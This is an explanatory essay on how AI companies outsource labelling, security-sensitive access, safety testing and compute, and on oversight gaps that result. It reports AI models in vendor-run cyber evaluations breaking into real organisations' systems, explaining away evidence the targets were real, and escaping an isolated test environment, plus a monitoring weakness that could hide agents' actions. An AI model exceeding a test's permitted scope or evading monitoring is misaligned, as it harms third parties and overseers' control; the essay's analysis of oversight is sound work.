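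In an older dispute, both the contractor and its client may have to pay. News Ghana's *Meta Ends Sama Contract, Leaving Over 1,100 Kenyan Workers Jobless* reports that 185 former content moderators are suing Sama and Meta for $1.6 billion over alleged illegal dismissal and blacklisting. The case concerns work for Meta, not OpenAI. In November 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Sama was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to creditors.

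The moderators could therefore win against Sama and collect very little, which is the judgment-proof problem described earlier. This makes a September 2024 ruling by Kenya's Court of Appeal more important. The court held that Meta can be sued in Kenya over the dismissals. It hasn't decided whether Meta is liable, but the moderators can at least pursue a defendant with money.

Kenyan labellers have also organised through the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns against low pay in AI training and moderation (Koebler, 2026, *'AI Is African Intelligence'*). Such a group could raise complaints that individuals are afraid to make, though an AI company has no general duty to respond.

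### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic's raters judge Gemini's answers and the AI summaries in Google's search results. Many have master's degrees or doctorates. WIRED reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic paid its directly employed "super raters" $28 to $32 an hour, while raters hired through its subcontractors, with two companies between them and Google, earned $18 to $22 for the same work.

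In 2019 Google announced that its American suppliers would have to pay their workers at least $15 an hour and provide health insurance, but it dropped the requirement in 2024. Google said the change would clarify that it was not the employer of its suppliers' workers, and Reuters noted that it might also help the company avoid bargaining with their unions. Under American labour law, a company that controls the pay and conditions of another firm's staff can count as their joint employer, so a company that imposes good standards on a vendor takes on some legal risk.

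That risk is also a problem for AI safety. Background checks and reporting rules are forms of control too, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company against writing too many of them into a vendor's contract. A rule about who may see an unreleased model is much less likely than a rule about wages to make the company an employer, but the company still has some incentive to leave it out.

The raters told the Guardian in 2025 that they sometimes had as little as 15 minutes for tasks that had once allowed 30. According to WIRED, GlobalLogic then laid off more than 200 of them in at least two rounds, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Two workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organise. One said GlobalLogic had fired him for raising pay transparency, and the other said it had fired him for speaking up for himself and his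 colleagues.

GlobalLogic declined to comment to WIRED. Google said the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for the raters' working conditions, and that it audited suppliers against a code of conduct. It also told the Guardian that ratings were one of many data points and did not directly affect its models. That may be true if Google uses the ratings only to measure quality, but it presumably changes its models when they score badly, so rushed ratings could still affect them indirectly.

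The raters complained mainly about employment, and the layoffs don't prove that GlobalLogic suppressed a safety warning. But they do suggest that a worker with a safety warning would weigh the risk of losing her job, and she would be raising it with the same managers, under the same deadlines.

### Do companies use vendors to get round hiring limits?

A hiring freeze normally limits the number of employees, so a manager who can't fill a post may still be able to buy the same labour from an agency. In 1982 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending, reviewed hiring freezes under Presidents Carter and Reagan. It warned that any savings could be lost to spending on overtime, part-time staff and contracts with private firms.

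President Trump's federal hiring freeze of January 2025 forbade agencies to use outside contracts to get round it. The freeze covered the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the US government's AI testing centre. The ban isn't evidence that the centre tried to evade the freeze.

In January 2025, the British department that runs the AI Security Institute published a review of digital government. The review attributed the public sector's heavy use of contractors, who cost about three times as much as permanent staff, to headcount limits and uncompetitive pay. This is good evidence that such limits lead public bodies to use contractors. But the review covered government technology in general and doesn't establish that the institute itself hired through agencies for this reason.

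There is even less evidence about AI companies. There seems to be no well-documented case of one using a vendor to evade a hiring freeze or a pay cap. Meta paused hiring in its AI division in August 2025 and was also a customer of Mercor, but Mercor supplies specialists for short projects, and those two facts don't show that these specialists replaced the researchers Meta had stopped recruiting.

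Even a proven case would usually involve evading a budget rule. It would affect a governance commitment only if that commitment counted staff, as in the earlier hypothetical promise that one in five researchers would work on safety.

### Which whistleblower laws protect a contract worker?

Whistleblower laws forbid an employer to punish someone for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing. Suppose one of Halden's virologists sees the unsafeguarded model give far more help with a virus than Halden admits in its public report. She tells the authorities, and a week later she has no more work. Whether these laws protect her depends on where she lives and who signed her contract.

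California's SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A virologist on Halden's payroll fits this definition well. She doesn't fit it if she does the same work while self-employed, because she isn't an employee, or through a vendor, because she isn't Halden's employee. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns, but they don't have to open it to anyone else.

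The California legislature had already passed a broader definition in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. That bill would have counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees for this purpose if they worked on the most serious risks.

Some freelancers in California may legally be employees already, because state law presumes employment unless the hiring company proves otherwise. Futurism mentions three class actions that challenge Mercor's use of independent contractors. But a worker who won such a case would probably become an employee of Mercor, which isn't a frontier developer.

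New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own, so the state's general labour law applies. That law covers individual independent contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A freelance virologist engaged by Halden would therefore be better protected in New York than in California. But the law concerns the practices of "the employer", so it might not protect a vendor's employee who reported something Halden had done, because her employer is the vendor.

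EU law has the widest coverage. The 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects the self-employed and anyone working under the supervision of a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It has applied to reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026. A company may reserve its internal reporting channel for its own workers, but others can report directly to the authorities. The main weakness is that workers far from Europe, such as a labeller in Nairobi dismissed by her Kenyan employer, would struggle to enforce their rights under EU law.

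US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report dangers from AI or violations of federal law. Congress would have to pass it before workers could rely on it.

| | Halden's employee | Freelancer engaged by Halden | Vendor's employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Covered if her job is managing the most serious risks | Not covered | Not covered |
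| New York, general labour law | Covered | Covered | Doubtful if the complaint is about Halden |
| EU directive | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Proposed US act | Covered | Covered | Less clear |

Protection can also depend on the kind of conduct a worker reports. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) advised a California working group while SB 53 was still a bill. The draft report seemed to protect reports of lawful but risky conduct only when the company had broken its own policies. Weil and colleagues objected that this would discourage companies from writing strong policies. It would also work poorly for contract workers, because a vendor's employee would have very little to report as a violation if the company's policy didn't cover vendors.

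#### The effect of confidentiality agreements

Nearly everyone who works on an unreleased model signs a confidentiality agreement. Most of what these agreements restrict is legitimate to restrict, such as selling a company's training methods to a rival. They cause trouble when they also make workers afraid to report a danger.

A confidentiality agreement usually can't stop a contract worker from going to the authorities. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected breach of law. The immunity expressly covers contractors and consultants. In the EU, workers can't sign away their rights under the Whistleblower Directive. The US immunity is narrower in one important way, because an AI company may do something dangerous without breaking any law.

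These rights do little for someone who doesn't know about them. A contract worker may have signed the agreement on a website, have no union or company lawyer to ask, and risk losing the next project if she asks the vendor. Going to a journalist is riskier than going to an official, since the American immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. Weil and colleagues recommended a clear reporting process or a hotline. A public hotline would especially help contract workers, because they could use it without knowing whose model they were working on.

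### The breach at Mercor

Mercor supplied several competing AI companies, which became a security problem in spring 2026. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the problem began on 27 March, when hackers published corrupted versions of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. The versions were available for about 40 minutes, and Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. An AI company that had vetted Mercor's staff perfectly could still have been exposed through software that Mercor had downloaded.

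Mercor confirmed the incident and said that it had moved promptly to contain it and that outside experts were investigating (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Much of the other information comes from less reliable sources. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including source code. The report that more than 40,000 people's names and Social Security numbers may have leaked is also based on court filings and hackers' claims. Mercor's customers were most worried about the possible exposure of AI companies' training methods, but early reports of it were unconfirmed.

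Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, and Anthropic had not publicly commented on its own exposure by early April.

Workers had filed at least seven class actions against Mercor by 23 April, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that Mercor had poor security, monitored contractors' computers and shared the monitoring data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims and calls them speculative. If they are true, clients could closely watch workers, many of whom couldn't find out who the clients were.

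The breach did limited damage to Mercor's prospects. By July, the company was already in talks to double its valuation (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Customers and investors evidently still wanted what it sold, so fear of losing business may give vendors less incentive to invest in security than one would hope.

The main safety commitments also didn't cover the breach, because they protect model weights and the reports don't claim that the hackers obtained any. They wouldn't have covered the same files if those had leaked from an AI company's own office either. The loss of training methods could still affect safety, because they can help a less careful developer build a more capable model.

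### The unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

A more direct failure followed within two weeks. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and offered it to selected organisations so they could repair their systems first. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and about 40 other organisations.

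Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. The Next Web adds that the group supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. These are fairly strong evidence that the access was real.

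On 22 April, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed only that the company was looking into a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's computer systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic had found no breach beyond the vendor's systems and no compromise of its own.

Bloomberg is the only source for several important details. It reported that a member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, which helped the others get in. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the group also used information hackers had taken from Mercor. If so, a leak at one vendor helped outsiders reach a restricted model through another. Bloomberg also reported that the group didn't use Mythos for cybersecurity purposes, according to Reuters' summary in Arab News, *Anthropic's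 Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Only the group, or Anthropic from its logs, could confirm that.

The restriction on Mythos applied to the model itself, so it covered the vendor's environment as much as Anthropic's offices. This commitment failed in practice because of an outside arrangement, but there is no evidence that Anthropic intended the failure or used the arrangement to avoid the commitment.

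It also tests Anthropic's 2025 argument that the few employees able to steal a model add little to the risk from its many users. That argument concerned biological and chemical weapons and models on general sale. Mythos had no general users, so the people with approved access accounted for most of the risk. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought thousands of people across the participating companies probably had access and called a leak nearly inevitable.

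The group doesn't appear to have copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access, but only after learning of it. Bloomberg reported that the group had been using the model for two weeks. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report," which doesn't make clear whether it knew before the journalists called.

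## What happens when safety testing is contracted out?

Outside testers often have more access to a dangerous model than labellers do. To measure how much harm a model could do, a tester may need a version without the usual safeguards, and may run it on computers that the AI company doesn't control. People gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems, and a testing firm's systems can be a weak point too.

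Companies still have good reasons to use outside testers. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its partners offer more varied test environments than it could build alone, and an independent view of its models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside advice changed its testing of the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. Before releasing the models, OpenAI trained them to be more dangerous to see what a malicious user could achieve. Outside assessors reviewed the method and recommended improvements. OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

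Someone also has to monitor the tests themselves. At Irregular, a testing firm, models attacked real organisations during exercises that were supposed to be sealed off, and nobody noticed for months.

### The open connection at Irregular

Irregular builds simulated computer networks and lets new AI models try to hack them. A typical exercise is a "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which the model has to break into a made-up company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The developer learns how useful the model would be to a real attacker, and there should be no victim because the company doesn't exist.

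Some of these networks had a live internet connection. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have gone online. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model broke into an organisation's real systems. In the most serious one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful software that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems.

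Neither company seems to have taken responsibility for isolating the networks. Irregular built the environment, while Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" and says neither company knew about the connection. It accepts that measures on both sides, such as checking the network before the tests or monitoring the runs live, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

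Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm's postmortem of 14 August, also describes the internet access as unintentional. In the scenario it discusses most, Irregular's engineers had invented a company name, and their background check missed a little-known website with the same name. Time pressure may have contributed, since Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations.

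Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Even a rate that low can produce incidents if Irregular runs enough simulations. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a series of 20,000 simulations would produce two incidents on average, with about an 86% chance of at least one.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

Anthropic started looking for incidents only because of an accident at OpenAI, which disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic began its own review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified the three incidents, the earliest from April, by 24 July. On 27 July, it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the attacks.

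Irregular then notified another customer, OpenAI, on 29 July that OpenAI models had also got online during tests and had attacked a real website, according to OpenAI's statement of 4 August (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had also told its models that they had no internet access. Meta, the third company affected, told Reuters that a misconfiguration at Irregular had given a Meta model internet access and that the model had then exploited a weakness in an outside service, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). As with Mercor, a problem at one shared supplier affected several competing AI companies.

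In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed the relevant transcripts, and staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, another outside organization, which had agreed to investigate. The earliest break-in therefore went undiscovered for at least six months, and staff found it partly because METR was going to investigate.

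Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of tests and training. It had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

### What stayed undisclosed

Irregular waited to publish its postmortem until the customers involved had commented publicly. The company argues that their later disclosures all refer to the issue Anthropic reported on 30 July and "are not materially separate incidents". This is plausible for OpenAI, whose account also involves a made-up name that matched a real website. But Anthropic's first three incidents took place in three different scenarios, and Irregular's post focuses on one of them.

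The post also doesn't give the total number of real-world break-ins or name the customers. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, called the post heavy on "marketing spin", in comments that The Blaze took from the Record. The Blaze is a partisan outlet, but readers can check in Irregular's post that the total is missing.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic has withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organisations that its models attacked, and a testing firm can't freely discuss its customers' unreleased models. But disclosing how many organisations the connection affected would not identify anyone. Outsiders don't have that number, or the dates that would show how long the connection was open.

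### How much of this was due to outsourcing?

In-house testing can go wrong just as badly. OpenAI ran the test that led to the Hugging Face attack in its own isolated environment, and its models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. At Irregular, by contrast, the connection was already open. An SC Media commentary on testing contracts warns against treating the two failures as the same. It adds that Hugging Face recovered records of roughly 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents.

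Outside testers can also monitor their tests well. On 25 July, the UK AI Security Institute, another outside tester, began tests in which it gave models internet access so that they could download tools. It found activity outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs, according to The Blaze. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, although OpenAI says it heard about the problem only on 3 August. The months of delay at Irregular therefore had more to do with poor monitoring than with outsourcing.

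The models were also part of the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four independent model failures. Anthropic similarly described them in July as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew part of that explanation in September and now says the models showed "biased reasoning", which explained away evidence that the targets were real, and "recklessness" in pursuing the task despite possible harm.

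In a simulation based on these incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A properly sealed network would have prevented the real attacks, but the models' behavior also depended on their training, which Irregular didn't do.

Outsourcing made oversight worse in one respect, because Anthropic's closer monitoring covered much of the work inside the company but, in practice, not a vendor's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had spent months tightening security and monitoring its own use of AI agents, but that this work left out evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For most evaluations, Anthropic ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Nothing suggests that the company hired the vendor, Irregular, to avoid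 its own monitoring, and Anthropic's in-house tests had gaps too.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and later resumed them under new conditions. Every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to certain practices. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. A live monitor should end any run that exceeds the permitted scope. These measures are sensible, but Anthropic still depends on the tester to carry them out, and SC Media points out that a contractual statement that a network is isolated doesn't prove that it is.

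### When the outsiders come inside

An independent assessor who examines the AI company itself usually works on the company's premises and systems. The company can then easily see what the assessor does, but it also controls much of what the assessor can see and tell the public.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried such an arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organization sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The researchers could look at internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

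The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden agents' actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. If the fixes work, the pilot improved safety regardless of what the public learned from it.

The public learned fairly little. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while everyone else got a broad summary on 22 October, about ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose any redactions, so readers can't tell whether something important is missing. The two organisations had agreed to these terms but said they expected more transparency in future.

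METR had better terms for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack the same summer. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR took no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR could say whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions. METR reported that they didn't, except where its text noted otherwise. The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's own inquiry or remedies.

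Time was a bigger constraint. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators initially had two days on site and were invited back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

METR published a statement about redactions for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The statement covered all four companies, so OpenAI could hardly have claimed that letting METR mention redactions was impractical.

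### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the AI research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo will place six researchers at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and check whether OpenAI would detect such behavior. Their access covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI also chooses which employees they may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names.

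In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes at length from OpenAI's publication terms with Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

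Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the monitoring system raised an alarm about a model and nobody read it for three weeks. Apollo finds no record of the delay, and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. Readers would at least know there was a gap, which they wouldn't have known under the summer pilot's terms.

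The other three agreements are narrower or less clearly assessments:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment. The two organisations are still discussing the scope of a second study, on monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
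- Goodfire will use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

That description makes Goodfire look more like a vendor than an independent assessor, and thezvi makes a similar point. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

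#### Is this the access Altman promised?

Thezvi notes that OpenAI's outside assessors have no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system, and that none of them is responsible for checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, wrote that outside auditors were negotiating over "small improvements to access and scope" during his last week. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

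OpenAI's own footnote about METR supports Balesni's complaint that the scope was restricted, though he may hold a grudge. According to thezvi, OpenAI's ostensible reason for firing him and two others was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may make remaining employees more careful about what they tell Apollo, which could affect the assessments.

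OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and says further embedded work will follow, according to ITPro. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 for about eight weeks, with broader access that includes information on how test results influence release decisions. The November agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, but OpenAI could still fulfil it. The agreements may already satisfy the White House accord, which doesn't specify how much an outside evaluator must see.

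### Can a business partner be independent?

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

Accenture was already a business partner. The two companies run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

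On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 researchers and practitioners, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says an evaluator shouldn't be owned or governed by an AI company, accept payment that depends on its findings, or have "other significant commercial business" with the company it evaluates. Accenture's joint group with Anthropic appears to fail the third condition, unless that business is too small to count as significant.

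The letter distinguishes the evaluation fee from other business because they create different incentives. Anthropic can promise to pay the same fee whatever Accenture finds. But a damaging report could still harm the joint group, and Accenture's managers would know that while writing it. For a similar reason, US law has since 2002 barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

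Anthropic's announcement addresses some of these concerns. The company says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models and that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* adds that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the arrangement isn't exclusive and that Anthropic planned to name other evaluators. These measures would reduce dependence on Accenture's judgement, but Accenture would still have a commercial interest in Anthropic's success.

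One advantage of a large consulting company is that it could survive losing Anthropic's fees, while a small specialist firm with two or three AI companies as customers might not. The conflict at Accenture is real even though some of the letter's signatories have an interest in the argument themselves. Jacob Steinhardt, who signed in a personal capacity, runs Transluce, which competes for this kind of work and has since signed up with OpenAI.

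Nonprofits face doubts about their independence too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. The letter's minimum conditions wouldn't settle this dispute, because they cover ownership, business and payment but not personal connections, which are much harder to measure.

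### Who pays, what they see and who decides on publication

The terms vary a great deal, even between assessors at the same company.

| Assessment | Who pays | What the assessor can see | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | Code, documents and some staff | OpenAI could redact; the assessors couldn't disclose this themselves |
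| METR on the Hugging Face attack | No payment from OpenAI | Six days on site | OpenAI could redact; METR could say whether it mattered |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI's policy is to offer payment | Agreed models, periods and questions; staff chosen by OpenAI | OpenAI can limit the evidence but not suppress a finding for being unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's policy is to offer payment | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results on internal-only models |
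| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's access | No agreed standard yet |

According to OpenAI's 2025 post on external testing, the company offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, some decline, and no payment depends on the results. This policy meets the letter's condition on contingent fees.

Refusing payment doesn't give an assessor control over publication. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post, according to METR (2026). METR also had an unpaid agreement to assess Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

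OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both concerns are legitimate, because an assessor may misunderstand a system or accidentally reveal how to attack it. But the contract excerpts OpenAI has published go further, requiring assessors to get its written approval before publishing work based on the collaboration and treating the contract's terms as confidential. An assessor bound by the confidentiality clause would need permission to tell readers how much control OpenAI had.

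Under the open letter's proposal, companies could redact only temporarily, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. The letter also calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits. Even an assessor with independent funding needs the company's permission to examine the next model, so it has some reason to please the company.

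METR's investigation of the Irregular incidents comes closer to meeting the letter's standard on access. Anthropic says METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, but both sides must agree to any extension.

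## Can rented computing power escape limits on training?

An outside assessor such as METR sees what the AI company agrees to show it. A cloud provider runs the company's work on its own machines, so it can tell how many chips the company is using, and for how long, without asking anyone's permission.

Most of the compute thresholds in AI laws apply whether a developer owned or rented its chips, so renting alone doesn't exempt a company. Renting also means that someone outside the company holds records that could confirm or contradict its figures. US export controls, by contrast, restricted who could buy advanced chips, and Chinese companies that couldn't buy them rented them in other countries.

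### What a cloud provider can see

A company that wants to train a model rents chips, and a fast network to connect them, for a set period. The cloud provider installs the machines in its data centre and supplies the power and cooling. The customer's engineers log in from their own offices, load their software and data, and start the training run. The provider usually bills for each hour that each chip is in use, so it has to record how many chips the customer uses and for how long.

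In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) worked out what cloud providers could learn from such records, partly through six interviews with large and small providers.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, location of users | Yes | Often |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
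| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably by slowing the work down |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers collect it | Partly, probably by slowing the work down |
| Code, training data, the model itself | Normally not | The provider can't see it anyway |

The chips and the hours put a ceiling on how much training a customer can have done. Suppose Halden rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. The most that Halden can have used is:

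20,000 × 10^15 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

That exceeds the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. But chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If Halden got 40% of the theoretical speed, it performed only about 6.2 × 10^25 operations. It may also have trained three smaller models, or spent half the time answering its users' questions. The provider can tell from the bill only that Halden could have crossed the threshold.

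The pattern of chip use helps distinguish training from other work. A large training run tends to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, has a different pattern. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that were trained on records of more than 3,000 computing jobs and could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy.

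They doubt that the result would carry over to a working data centre, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even 95% accuracy might not be enough. If a provider checked 1,000 large jobs of which only ten were reportable, a 5% error rate would wrongly flag about 50 of the others, and each mistake could lead the provider to report an innocent customer to a regulator.

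The purpose of a training run is much harder for a cloud provider to see than its scale. Training a model on virology uses about as much power as training one on contract law. Heim and colleagues say that a provider can't currently check what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data. So if Halden had promised to pause halfway through training to test its model, its provider might notice that the chips were idle for a week but couldn't tell whether Halden had run any tests.

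Confidential computing could make limits on training easier or harder to enforce. It keeps a customer's work encrypted even while the chips are processing it, so the provider's staff can't see it. Heim and colleagues think that, with more development, the technology could also let a customer prove one fact about a training run without revealing the rest.

### Know-your-customer checks

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their customers, much as banks must before moving large sums for theirs. At the time, American providers had no obligation to verify who was renting their most advanced AI chips.

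Under the proposal, the provider would begin a know-your-customer check when a customer's use approached a compute threshold, set at about the level of the largest models of the day. The provider would establish the company's legal identity, its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control it or own at least a quarter of it). It would ask what the computing was for and whether the customer was subletting the machines. It would then watch for unexpected use, such as a customer that claimed to be running a finished model but seemed to be training a new one, and report high-risk cases to the government.

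The question about subletting is probably the most useful of these, because a provider that has checked its direct customer thoroughly may still not know who is using the chips if that customer rents them out again.

Egan and Heim draw warnings from banking. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Compliance has since become expensive, costing US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expected compliance to cost far less in computing because so few providers and customers work at the necessary scale. That was a fair assumption in 2023, but a fixed threshold covers more customers as training runs grow, and they wanted the government to review it regularly.

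A customer can also split its training across several providers so that none of them sees all of it, and US competition law may limit how much those providers can share with one another.

The US government took up part of the idea in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report large training runs by foreigners. The rule wouldn't have applied to an American company like OpenAI renting from an American one like Microsoft, and Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend the checks to domestic customers. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of the proposal, and no final rule seems to have followed.

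Others have since proposed both more ambitious and more modest versions. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that auditors receive continuous, anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. One method he describes is to send a test message to chips at random. If a chip doesn't answer in time, the auditor learns that it may be busy with an undeclared training run, but learns nothing about the content of that run.

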